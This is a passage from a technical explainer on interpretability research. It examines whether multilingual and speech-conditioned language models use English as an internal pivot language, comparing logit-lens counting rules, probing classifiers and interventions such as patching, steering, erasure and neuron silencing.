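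mass(*z*) = sum of *p*(*v*) over the tokens *v* that can begin the word in language *z*

share(*z*) = mass(*z*) / total mass of all candidate languages

If each of the three tokens counts for one language, the total is 0.45, and the shares are 44% English, 33% Chinese and 22% Spanish. If the researcher had not included Chinese, the total would be 0.30 and the English share would rise to 67%, with no change in the model.

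Dividing by the total also hides how large the total was. Values of 0.0020, 0.0015 and 0.0010 would give the same percentages, even though the lens would have put more than 99% of its probability on other tokens. Wendler and colleagues avoided this problem by plotting the probabilities themselves.

In their version of the rule, any token that matches the beginning of a word counts towards that word, so "f", "fl" and "flow" all count towards "flower". The token "president" matches the first nine letters of *presidente*, so it would count for Spanish as well as English. Spanish would then have a mass of 0.30, which is 46% of the three languages' total, ahead of English with 31% and Chinese with 23%.

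The third rule needs no list of translations. Wu and colleagues used it for the comparison of Llama, Baichuan-2 and BLOOM on whole sentences. They counted how often each token occurs in web text in each language, then applied Bayes' rule, treating all languages as equally likely beforehand:

*P*(*z* | *v*) = *P*(*v* | *z*) / sum of *P*(*v* | *z*′) over all candidate languages *z*′

share(*z*) = sum of *P*(*z* | *v*) × *p*(*v*) over the whole vocabulary

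Suppose "president" is nine times as common in English text as in Spanish text and never occurs in Chinese text, so it counts as 90% English and 10% Spanish. Suppose also that the other two words each occur in only one language, and that the remaining 0.55 of the probability lies on tokens such as digits, which are equally common in all three languages. The shares are then 36% English, 33% Chinese and 30% Spanish. Tokens unrelated to the word account for almost exactly half of the English share and more than half of the other two.

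Treating the languages as equally likely is a cautious choice. Under this rule, a token that is equally common in English and French text counts as half English and half French. If the researcher instead assumed that 90% of text is English, the token would count as 90% English. Wu and colleagues point out that a realistic assumption would have increased the dominant language's lead.

The rule always produces a leading language, even when the closest tokens are mostly meaningless symbols, as in BLOOM's middle layers.

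Bayazit and colleagues use a fourth rule for ordinary text, where several next words could be correct. They decode a short continuation from an intermediate layer and pass it to GlotLID, a program that identifies the language of a text:

share(*z*) = average of *G*(*z* | continuation *s*) over the sampled continuations *s*

*G* is GlotLID's score for a language, rescaled so that the scores of all the candidate languages add up to 1. In one version, the continuation always uses the top token. In the other, the researchers draw five continuations at random, choosing each token from the most probable ones that together make up 90% of the probability. For the invented state, the first version might produce "president of the", giving a score of nearly 100% English. The second might produce two English continuations, two Chinese and one Spanish.

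The same state therefore gives these results:

| Rule | English | Chinese | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top token | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Known translations, each token counted once | 44% | 33% | 22% |
| The same, without Chinese as a candidate | 67% | Not counted | 33% |
| Known translations, shared beginnings counted twice | 31% | 23% | 46% |
| Bayes' rule over token frequencies | 36% | 33% | 30% |
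| Five sampled continuations (one possible draw) | 40% | 40% | 20% |

### Tokens that belong to several languages

"President" is also a Dutch and a Swedish word, and *presidente* is Italian and Portuguese as well as Spanish. If the second rule included Italian and Portuguese as candidates, each with a mass of 0.10, the English share would fall from 44% to 31%. Names are even harder to assign to a language, because *Osaka* has the same spelling in most languages that use the Latin alphabet. A match on *Osaka* shows that the model has identified the city, but not in which language.

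Wendler and colleagues give "an" as an example of a token common in English, French and German. They removed word pairs that share a first token, such as *photographier* and "photograph", as well as mistranslations, which left 56 French words and 115 Russian ones. To avoid shared tokens, Zhang and colleagues tested only Chinese, Japanese and Russian.

Filtering out French words that resemble their English translations makes the language label more reliable, but the result may not hold for the excluded words, which make up a large part of French vocabulary. Bayazit and colleagues kept these words in their translation tests, so a token like "photo" can be counted as English when the model is starting to write a French word. This problem should be much smaller for Arabic, Hindi or Chinese, where the correct word and its English translation rarely share a token.

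About 15 French and 14 Dutch words in Schut and colleagues' list of 75 are spelled the same as in English. Schut and colleagues count no such words for German, apparently because German nouns start with a capital letter, but the list includes *Bus*, *Hand* and *Taxi*, which a program that ignored capitals would treat as English too.

Chinese and Japanese also share characters. The Chinese for "heart" is 心脏 and the Japanese is 心臓, so the token 心 could be the start of either. The Japanese tokens found in Aya-23 during English-to-Chinese translation are therefore weaker evidence for an intermediate language other than English. Trinley and colleagues chose a word list with little overlap and applied a probability threshold of 0.1 to reduce false matches, but accept that some overlap between Japanese and Chinese probably remains. Counting only tokens with Japanese kana, which Chinese does not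 use, would settle whether the Japanese readings are real.

### What the vocabulary makes easy to find

A word is easier to find if it has its own token. In Llama 3.1's vocabulary, 55 of Schut and colleagues' 75 English words are single tokens, compared with 20 of the 64 French words counted. In Gemma 2, the figures are 66 and 39. Counting only whole words therefore tends to favour English. The Qwen3-Omni count discarded tokens that were not real words, so it may have missed languages whose words the model's vocabulary splits into fragments.

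This does not mean that the vocabulary produces the English readings by itself. If it did, English should appear most often in models that split the other language into the most pieces. For Mandarin, the four models that Schut and colleagues tested do not follow that pattern:

| Model | Average tokens per Mandarin word | Mandarin words whose English equivalent appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-27B | 1.41 | 71% |
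| Aya-23-35B | 1.47 | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 1.80 | 55% |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 3.52 | 69% |

Of the four models, Gemma splits Mandarin words the least and shows the most English. The models also differ in training and size, so this comparison cannot rule out an effect of splitting, but something else must explain most of the difference between Gemma and Aya.

Estonian provides another check, this time on Wendler and colleagues' tokenisation explanation for the repetition task. When they ran the task in Estonian on the smallest Llama-2 model, Estonian also overtook English in the intermediate layers, although only one of the 99 Estonian words was a single token. A model's ability to copy a word without an English phase therefore cannot depend only on the word being a single token.

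Counting tokens by script can mislead in early layers, before the lens shows anything meaningful. Qian and Scherrer added up the probability of all tokens in each script while Gemma-3 4B translated from English. In translations into Norwegian, Latin script had about 50% of the probability in every layer up to 15. In translations into Russian, Cyrillic had only 5–10% until layer 23, then rose to 97% near the end.

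A researcher who counted all Latin-script tokens as English would find a lot of English in the first 15 layers, where copying hidden states had almost no effect on the output language. At layer 16, Latin-script tokens held 56% of the probability, but function words that exist only in English held about 1%. Counting only these function words gives a more believable measure of English, although it would miss an English pivot that consisted only of nouns and verbs.

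### When a language identifier gets it wrong

Language identifiers recognise typical words and letter sequences, so they need enough text. Qian and Scherrer warn that identifiers may fail on single short outputs in closely related languages. To find the layer where the output switched between Norwegian and Swedish, they instead counted letters that only one of the two languages uses (*æ* and *ø* for Norwegian, *ä* and *ö* for Swedish).

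The chart of switching layers omits one comparison, between Kashmiri and Hindi. Even without intervention, the identifier labelled 91.8% of Gemma's attempts at Kashmiri as Hindi. The identifier may have confused the two languages because they share a script in this dataset. Gemma's Kashmiri was also very poor, so it may actually have written Hindi. The percentage alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

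Those outputs were whole translated sentences, whereas the logit lens gives one token at a time. A token is often only a few letters long and may have no single correct language label. *Es*, for example, is a word in Spanish and German and an ending in French and English. A language identifier still has to assign it one language, and may assign the one in which the string appeared most often in its training data.

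### Three methods applied to the same hidden states

Even a perfect list of tokens would depend on how the researcher decoded them. Bayazit and colleagues tested how much the choice of decoding method matters by applying three methods to the same hidden states in text models. They used up to 12 models, from GPT-2 to the highly multilingual Apertus-8B, and up to 27 languages.

Two of the methods decode words, one with the plain logit lens and the other with a tuned lens. The researchers trained the tuned lens on equal amounts of web text from each of the 27 languages, so the training data did not favour English.

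The third method, a Gaussian mixture model, decodes no words. For each layer, the researchers collected hidden states from up to 100 texts per language and fitted a Gaussian distribution to each language, which records the average state and how widely the states vary around it. A new hidden state *h* then gets a share for each language according to how well it fits:

share(*z*) = density of *h* under the Gaussian for *z* / sum of the densities for all candidate languages

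The lens shows which language's words a state would produce, while this classifier identifies the language whose texts usually lead to similar states. A state could resemble those from other French texts and still produce an English word.

The researchers first repeated the copying, fill-in and translation tasks from earlier work, using the known-translation rule and the plain lens. When translating between two non-English languages, Llama-2 often kept a fairly high probability on the English word. That probability was lower in Aya-23 and lower still in Apertus, where the probability of the target language rose earlier.

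They then compared all three methods on exam-style questions in ten non-English languages, reading five positions from the middle of each question. The plain logit lens showed the most English, while the tuned lens and the classifier gave more weight to the language of the question. The gap between the plain lens and the classifier was largest in models with moderate multilingual ability, such as Llama 3.1, where the lens still showed a lot of English at depths where the classifier already favoured the language of the question.

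In Apertus, both methods found little English in the late layers, but they did not always agree on the main language. The classifier sometimes gave the highest share to a language that was neither English nor the language of the question.

The classifier and the plain lens give very different results for OLMo-2, a model trained mainly on English. According to the classifier, the model kept the languages apart through nearly all its layers and rarely moved away from the language of the text, but the plain lens showed it moving to another language fairly often. The choice of method could therefore determine whether a researcher concludes that OLMo-2 has a pivot.

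### Training, instruction tuning and the list of candidates

Bayazit and colleagues measured how often the plain lens and the classifier gave the same leading language at different stages of training. They used ten saved versions each of OLMo-2 and Apertus, from 210 billion training tokens to about 4 trillion. Agreement stayed low throughout, especially in Apertus, which suggests that the methods don't disagree only because a model is unfinished.

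The methods also gave different results for when the languages settled during training. In OLMo-2, the classifier assigned states firmly to one language from the earliest version, while the lens's assignments became firmer over the first 20–30% of training. In Apertus, both methods' results changed sharply between about 20% and 40% of training, mostly in the late layers.

The researchers expected instruction tuning, the later training that teaches a model to follow requests, to lead to more English, because its data is often less multilingual. It made little difference, and neither did the subject of the questions. The tuning result is useful for speech research because most audio-conditioned language models build on instruction-tuned text models, but the comparison did not cover the other ways speech training changes a model.

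With 21 candidate languages instead of 9, the leading language had a lower share on average and differed from the language of the text more often. To avoid counting narrow leads in the training comparison, the researchers counted another language only if its share was at least 60%. Even with a threshold, the count depends on which languages are candidates. In the invented state, English would miss the threshold with 44%, but would pass it with 67% if the researcher left out Chinese.

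### Reasons to distrust each method

The methods err in different directions, and the study cannot establish which is right because nobody can observe a latent language directly.

| Method | Language it tended to favour | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Plain logit lens | English | It may favour common English tokens whatever the state contains |
| Tuned lens | The language of the task | It may copy the final answer back into earlier layers |
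| Gaussian classifier | The language of the text | It may respond to script, or to a record of the input language |

The case against the plain lens rests partly on the earlier finding that it systematically overrates some tokens. The model also uses the unembedding matrix to choose output words, and a model trained mostly on English has mostly learned to choose English ones. Bayazit and colleagues suggest that the matrix keeps an English bias even when the state itself looks less English. But this bias cannot easily explain why the lens shows the *correct* English word, such as "flower" for *fleur*. The state must contain some information about flowers, even if the word appears in English because of the matrix.

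The tuned lens has the opposite problem, because its training can hide an English phase. Bayazit and colleagues accept that their result is consistent with this, so finding less English with a tuned lens is weak evidence against a pivot through English.

The classifier does not use the output vocabulary, but it may be detecting script or tokenisation rather than language, since Hindi and French texts differ in all three. Bayazit and colleagues respond by showing similar results for science, social science and arts questions, but changing the subject leaves the script the same, so this does not test whether the classifier relies on script. They also added six languages chosen for overlap in script or family, such as Urdu and Marathi, and the overall curves kept much the same shape. A better test would be to write the same Hindi sentences in Latin letters and check whether the classifier still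 labels them Hindi.

A more basic limit is that the classifier learned from texts labelled by input language. It could therefore classify a state as French just because the state records that the input is French, however the content is represented. The classifier's low English share is evidence against the idea that everything in the state turns into English, which few researchers propose. It is much weaker evidence about whether the content passes through English.

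Comparisons between models measured with the same method are more reliable than any single percentage. The plain lens and the classifier give different amounts of English for a given layer, but both show less in Apertus than in Llama-2. But the study found no simple rule linking a model's multilingual ability to the pattern across its layers, so even this comparison needs more than two models.

### Applying the rules to speech

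Speech input contains no script. Everyday Hindi and Urdu sound much alike, and nothing in a recording shows whether the words should be written in Devanagari or in Arabic letters. A classifier of hidden states at audio positions could not rely on the script directly, but it could learn to recognise microphones, background noise or reading style. If trained on the recordings from the twelve-language adapter study, for example, it might partly learn to tell FLEURS from Common Voice. Training and testing it on a single collection, with several speakers per language, would reduce this risk.

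If the classifier were trained on written text instead, it would confidently assign a language even to a speech state far from every state produced by written text, because its shares always add up to 100%. The researcher would need to check the densities before converting them to shares.

Identifying the language of a continuation also transfers badly to audio, except in interleaved models. A decoded word can come next in a text sentence, but in the common design an audio position is followed by more audio, and the model was probably never trained on inputs with a written word in the middle of a recording.

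Sound-alikes are the most serious difficulty. Suppose the lens gives these invented probabilities while a French speaker says *mort*:

| Token | Probability | Relation to *mort* |
|---|---|---|
| "more" | 0.20 | English sound-alike |
| *mort* | 0.10 | Transcription |
| "died" | 0.05 | English translation |
| 死 (die) | 0.05 | Chinese translation |

Labelling each token by its language gives 63% English, 25% French and 13% Chinese. Under the known-translation rule, "more" does not count because it does not begin any translation of *mort*, and the result is 50% French, 25% English and 25% Chinese. The first result looks like an English pivot, while the second looks mostly like transcription. The top-token rule would also give English, as would any rule based on how common a token is in English text.

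The known-translation rule therefore suits speech best, as long as the researcher has an aligned transcript and avoids words that resemble their English translations, such as *presidente*. When "president" appears at an audio position, it could be a translation, an English word that sounds like the audio, or the first part of *presidente* before the speaker has finished saying it.

Word fragments make language labels less reliable at audio positions than in most text studies. For the French word *possible*, the nearest tokens in Phi-4-Multimodal included "es", "ce" and "base". "Base" is an ordinary word in English, French, Spanish and Italian, and *ce* is a French word. A language identifier that labelled all three as English would add them to the English share, even though they could equally be pieces of French. A fairer count would put tokens that fit several languages in a separate category,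 as Schut and colleagues did for identical words, and report the size of that category.

The shares from text experiments are also a poor guide to what to expect at audio positions. Trinley and colleagues compared translation tasks in which a language was the input, the output or neither. A language's probability in the middle of the models changed significantly for 12 of 13 languages when it was the output, compared with 7 when it was the input. In a model that receives the recording before the request, the requested output language cannot influence the audio positions.

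Unrelated recordings in the same language are a useful control for single words, and they can also show how much of an English share comes from the counting rule. If the search for "died" and its translations gives 44% English for recordings of *mort* and 40% for recordings about trains, most of the 44% comes from the vocabulary, the lens or the choice of candidates. Comparing the candidates' probabilities before dividing them by their total would show whether the word itself became more probable in the recordings of *mort*.

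Trying several rules adds little computing time if the researcher plans for it. The first two rules need only the saved top tokens and target-word probabilities. Bayes' rule uses the whole vocabulary, so the program has to calculate each language's share while the model runs, before it discards the rest of the distribution.

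## Testing whether the model uses what the readout shows

Even a careful count of languages shows only which words the hidden states resemble. The later layers may not use those words. If "died" is readable at the positions for *mort* but the model answers from other information in the same states, the English word is a by-product rather than a pivot.

In *Represented but Ignored*, Peng and Nuchged (2026) found a signal of this kind in four audio-conditioned language models. They used recordings of the same words in different tones of voice, such as a sentence spoken as a question and as a statement. They compared the logit lens scores for words like "question" and "statement" just before the model's answer. In every model, more than 80% of the time, a random question scored higher for "question" than a random statement did. Yet one model, DeSTA2.5-Audio, recognised questions no better from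 the recording than from the transcript alone.

Peng and Nuchged then strengthened the signal, either by adding a direction for the category or by copying in the state from a matching recording. This shifted the answers as predicted, but it pushed them towards one category in general instead of correcting the wrong ones. A model can therefore respond to a signal it normally underuses when that signal is artificially strengthened.

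The main kinds of intervention support different conclusions:

| Intervention | What the researcher changes | What the researcher measures | What a positive result shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | Hidden states, replaced with those from another run | Whether the answer changes | The copied states hold something that affects the answer |
| Layer deletion | One layer, which the model skips | Accuracy lost | The model needs something that the layer computes |
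| Steering | A direction, added to the hidden states | Change in the answer's probability | The model can respond to that direction |
| Erasure | Directions that predict a label, removed from the hidden states | Accuracy lost | The model needs something in those directions |
| Neuron intervention | Selected numbers inside the layers | Change in the output's language or accuracy | Those neurons can affect the output |

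### Putting the sound back into Qwen3-Omni

Fan and colleagues took ten clips that Qwen3-Omni answered correctly from the real audio but incorrectly when they set the spectrogram to zero. They reran the zeroed clips and replaced the hidden states at the audio positions with those from the real-audio run, one group of layers at a time. The last column shows how much of the logit difference between the two runs each replacement recovered.

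| Layers patched | Correct answers restored | Difference recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Early (before 17) | 10 of 10 | 95.7% |
| Middle (17–38) | 9 of 10 | 89.1% |
| Late (after 38) | 0 of 10 | 4.8% |

The early result is weak evidence about what the early layers do. Once the states from the normal run are patched into them, every later layer works from those states, so the rest of the run is almost the same as if the model had been given the clip. A patch can succeed at layer 5 even if the important step happens at layer 25.

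The middle result is more informative because in the zeroed run, the text positions, which hold the written question, received no information about the sound before layer 17. They must therefore have been able to collect what they needed from that layer on. Patching the middle layers at the text positions also restored nine answers. By the late layers, the text positions no longer seem to need the audio positions.

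In the earlier comparison of real and mismatched recordings, the real ones had their largest advantage at the audio positions in the late layers. Patching those positions in those layers restored no answers, so the lens's clearest readout came from states that had almost no further effect on the reply.

Patching one layer at a time, as Qian and Scherrer did with text, would locate the transfer better. Their control with unrelated examples would also show whether an answer depends on the right recording or whether any real sound would produce it.

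The patching experiment shows that Qwen3-Omni uses audio content. It can't show whether the model uses text or English, because a patch copies the whole hidden state. That state may encode the sound, a written word, its translations and the speaker's language, and any of these could have restored the answer.

### Deleting one layer at a time

Fan and colleagues also made the model skip one layer at a time, passing that layer's input straight to the next. Over 40 clips, skipping layer 0 lowered accuracy by 65 percentage points. Skipping any single interior layer lowered it by at most 10 points, or four clips. Excluding layer 0, the average loss within each group of layers was within one point of zero.

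They interpret layer 0 as where the model takes in the sound. But skipping a layer also affects how the model processes the written question, so some of the loss could come from there. Running the same deletions on written questions without audio would separate the effect on text from the effect on sound. On the recording about Kennedy's assassination, skipping layer 0 or 1 stopped "assassination" from forming at the audio positions, which come before the question. Skipping layer 47 stopped the model from giving a valid answer. No single deletion removed the answer word from the lens output.

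The model may still need the middle layers even though deleting any one of them causes little loss, because several layers may add similar information. An English pivot spread over ten layers would survive the deletion of one, and so would a language-neutral concept. Deleting several neighbouring layers together would test for this redundancy, but it would still remove what those layers add in every language at once.

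### Steering SALMONN with English words

Wu and colleagues played SALMONN 1,000 animal sounds and asked, "Is this animal a mammal?" They then tried to change which animal the model represented, replacing mammals with random non-mammals and non-mammals with mammals. For a barking dog, for example, they could subtract the unembedding vector for "dog" from the one for "frog", multiply the result by a chosen strength and add it at layer 13.

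They measured the probability of "Yes" as a share of the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". This share fell for mammal sounds and rose for the others, and stronger interventions had larger effects. They report the sizes of these effects only as curves on a graph. Because the answer is "Yes" or "No", the added vector can't produce this result just by making the model repeat "frog". But a vector that merely disrupted the state might also move both groups towards 50%, so a random vector of the same length would be a useful comparison.

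The result shows that SALMONN can use word vectors added to its representation of a sound. It doesn't show that the model turns barking into "dog" without those added vectors, or that English words work better than words in other languages.

English steering would succeed if SALMONN used an English pivot, because the vector would replace one English word with another. It could also succeed if the concepts were language-neutral. Suppose that the direction from "dog" to "frog" has two parts:

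English direction = part shared by all languages + part specific to English

The French direction from *chien* to *grenouille* would have the same shared part and a different specific part. If the English and French directions have a cosine similarity of 0.6, adding a vector of length 10 along the English direction also moves the state 6 units along the French one. The model's answer would still change if later layers responded only to the shared part.

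Wu and colleagues recognise this problem for text, pointing out that "Good" minus "Bad" may resemble *Bueno* minus *Malo*. To steer across languages, they therefore used differences between middle-layer hidden states. They consider the problem less serious for other kinds of data, and used unembedding vectors for SALMONN. But SALMONN's vocabulary includes words from several languages, so the objection applies to it too.

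Their text experiment includes the language comparison that the audio experiment lacks. They steered the sentiment of Spanish and Chinese text with words from either English or the text's own language, and conclude that both work about equally well. One result, however, favours English. When they steered Llama-2's Spanish text towards negative sentiment, the Spanish words left the average score at 0.14, while the English words lowered it to 0.10.

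Schut and colleagues, who found a more general advantage for English, also compared the steering vectors. Vectors for the same concept in different languages were fairly similar, especially in the early middle layers, but part of the difference between them came from the language. This fits the two-part picture and means that a successful English intervention almost always changes something the languages share.

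### Erasing text from Ultravox and Qwen2-Audio

Billa tested whether two models need the text that becomes readable in their layers. The method, LEACE, finds the directions that let a linear classifier predict a label and removes them while changing the hidden states as little as possible. Billa applied it at nine layers at once so that the model could not recover information removed at one of them from another.

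Three erasers targeted text. The first used labels for the first word of each utterance, the second used the sequence of letters over time, and the third used how often each letter occurred. One control removed random directions, and another removed directions that predict pitch and loudness. The table gives accuracy on spoken English versions of three tasks: choosing one of four news topics (guessing would give about 25%), judging whether a sentence is positive or negative (about 50%), and answering commonsense questions with five options (about 20%).

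| What Billa erased | Dimensions | Ultravox: topic / sentiment / commonsense | Qwen2-Audio: topic / sentiment / commonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 82.9% / 86.1% / 70.4% | 80.6% / 83.0% / 63.6% |
| First word | 159 | 0.0% / 0.0% / 0.1% | 0.0% / 0.0% / 0.0% |
| Letter sequence | 49 | 9.0% / 63.8% / 44.9% | 0.0% / 0.0% / 0.0% |
| Letter frequency | 48 | 5.9% / 19.4% / 19.6% | 20.1% / 35.5% / 6.5% |
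| Pitch and loudness | 2 | 70.0% / 70.4% / 50.8% | 75.1% / 79.1% / 57.1% |
| Random directions | 159 | 78.9% / 84.6% / 58.6% | 74.0% / 79.5% / 51.0% |

Billa concludes that both models need their internal text representations. The contrast with random directions supports this, but the 0% scores suggest that the models had stopped giving valid answers. A model that had lost only the content of the speech could still guess, and would be right about half the time on sentiment.

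The likely reason is that Billa applied the erasers both while the models processed the recording and while they wrote their replies. Directions that predict spoken words may overlap with those that a model needs to write any word. Erasing only at the audio positions would test the models' use of the speech without damaging their ability to reply.

The random control also removes the same number of directions, but not necessarily the same amount of information. In a state of about 4,096 numbers, 159 random directions hold on average 3.9% (159 / 4,096) of the state's squared length. Directions that predict words could hold much more.

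The control for pitch and loudness has a different weakness. Removing just two dimensions lowered Ultravox's sentiment score by 15.7 points, compared with 1.5 points for removing 159 random ones. Billa suggests that the synthetic voices in this task may have exaggerated the effect. In Qwen2-Audio, erasing pitch and loudness also made the text harder to decode, so it did not remove only information about sound.

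Billa's comparison of unmodified models gives cleaner evidence about whether speech models rely on text. Billa matched each speech model with a cascade, in which Whisper transcribes the speech and the speech model's own underlying text model answers from the transcript, so that both had the same reasoning ability. When Ultravox and its cascade both got a news topic wrong, they gave the same wrong topic 96% of the time, against 33% by chance. Ultravox therefore seems to use much the same information as a transcript contains. Qwen2-Audio's answers matched its cascade's less closely, especially on sentiment.

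Neither experiment isolates English, because a transcript of English speech is both the spoken words and English text. A better test would fit one eraser to hidden states from written French and another to those from written English, then apply each at the audio positions for French speech. Repeating the erasure on French recordings with English labels wouldn't isolate English either, because if *mort* always had the label "died", the eraser would remove the same directions as if the label were *mort*.

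### Changing neurons that differ by language

Two studies from 2026 address the question of language more directly by changing individual neurons (single numbers in a layer's internal calculations). Nakai, Suresh and Demberg (2026), in *Generation-Step-Aware Framework for Cross-Modal Representation and Control*, tried to switch the output language of Qwen2-Audio and SeamlessM4T, an encoder-decoder model that translates speech and text.

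They had the models transcribe synthetic speech in German, Spanish, French, Chinese and Japanese, and ranked neurons by how well their activity identified each language. They then set the 1,000 highest- and 1,000 lowest-ranked neurons for a target language to their median values. As controls, they did the same with random neurons and neurons from the middle of the ranking.

In SeamlessM4T, using selected neurons to push Chinese transcription towards German raised the share of tokens in Latin script to 95.6%, while the controls stayed below 1%. These neurons were found with speech, but intervening on them also raised the share to 59.0% when the model repeated written Chinese. Speech and text therefore share some of the neurons that influence the output language. But the outputs were often poor. In a manual check of German and Chinese, half of the speech outputs collapsed into repetition.

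The effect was weaker in Qwen2-Audio. When the researchers pushed German transcription towards Chinese, 26–32% of tokens came out in Chinese characters, depending on where in the reply they had selected the neurons. Pushing Chinese towards German produced no more Latin script than changing random neurons did.

Nakai and colleagues never used English as a target language, so their results don't show whether English has a special role. The neurons they studied also control which language the model writes in, which may differ from the language closest to its concepts. A model could work entirely through English and still have neurons that switch its final output from German to Chinese.

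The method for selecting neurons also matters. Le and Li (2026) argue in *CRANE* that selecting neurons by their activity confuses a neuron's preference for a language with its importance to that language. A neuron can be active whenever the input is French without contributing to the answer. Le and Li instead selected neurons in text models by the effect of intervening on them. Silencing the neurons selected for one language reduced performance most in that language, but often affected other languages too.

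The speech experiment closest to a fair comparison of languages concerns emotion. In *Multilingual Emotion Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models*, Zhao, Koehn and colleagues (2026) used recordings in one language at a time to find neurons that respond to a particular emotion. They selected the same fraction of neurons, 0.5%, for each of eight languages, then silenced them while four models identified emotions in other languages. The table shows results for French, German, Persian and Russian, which were not used to select neurons. Each figure is the loss in accuracy, in percentage points, beyond the loss from silencing neurons for other emotions.

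| Model | English neurons | Mandarin neurons | Urdu neurons | Neurons from all eight languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio-Flamingo-3 | 5.6 | 4.8 | 4.6 | 9.9 |
| Kimi-Audio | 12.8 | 12.5 | 15.0 | 19.3 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 7.9 | 9.5 | 8.3 | 9.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 6.8 | 5.9 | 3.8 | 7.9 |

In two of the four models, silencing the English neurons had a larger effect than silencing those of any other language. Amplifying the English neurons had the largest effect in only one model. If these models processed emotion across languages through English, the English neurons should have the largest effect more consistently.

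Zhao and colleagues used only one collection of recordings per language, so the differences could reflect acting style or recording conditions. A model can also recognise anger from a voice without translating any words, so the result doesn't apply directly to *mort*. But the study shows that researchers can compare equal-sized interventions from different languages in a speech model.

### Equal interventions in several languages

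No published study appears to have made this comparison for the meaning of spoken words. A suitable test would pair French recordings that mention a dog with a written German question asking whether the animal is a mammal. The model would answer *ja* or *nein*, so neither the input nor the output would be in English.

The researcher would then try to replace the dog with a frog at the audio positions, using three directions: "dog" to "frog", *chien* to *grenouille*, and 狗 to 青蛙 in Chinese. Each direction would come from middle-layer states for matching written sentences, and the researcher would scale all three to the same length. The effect of a direction in language *z* is the change in how strongly the model favours *nein*:

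effect(*z*) = log( *p*(*nein*) / *p*(*ja*) ) with the direction added − the same quantity without it

Running the test at each layer would separate several of the hypotheses:

| Hypothesis | English direction | French direction | Chinese direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into English | Strong once the English word has formed | Strong only before that | Weak |
| English-biased concept space | Strongest | Weaker | Weaker |
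| Language-neutral concepts | About equal | About equal | About equal |
| Transcription in French | Weak | Strong | Weak |

These are ideal patterns. The directions probably overlap, so even the "weak" ones should have some effect. English could also have the strongest effect just because its direction is less noisy, which might explain its advantage in the text steering experiments too.

To check this, the researcher could average the directions over many languages and subtract the average from each one. The remainder of the English direction is the part other languages don't share. If adding this remainder still changed the answer, and adding French and Chinese remainders of the same length did not, the model would be responding to something specific to English. Random directions would show how much of the effect comes from disturbing the model, and unrelated English pairs, such as "chair"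 to "table", would show how much comes from adding any English at all.

Adding a direction would still show only that the model can respond to it, as in the experiments on tone of voice. The researcher should therefore also remove the English remainder from the unmodified states for *chien* and compare the loss with that from removing the French and Chinese remainders. If the model still recognised the dog without the English remainder, it would not need that remainder to answer, even if the logit lens had ranked "dog" first.
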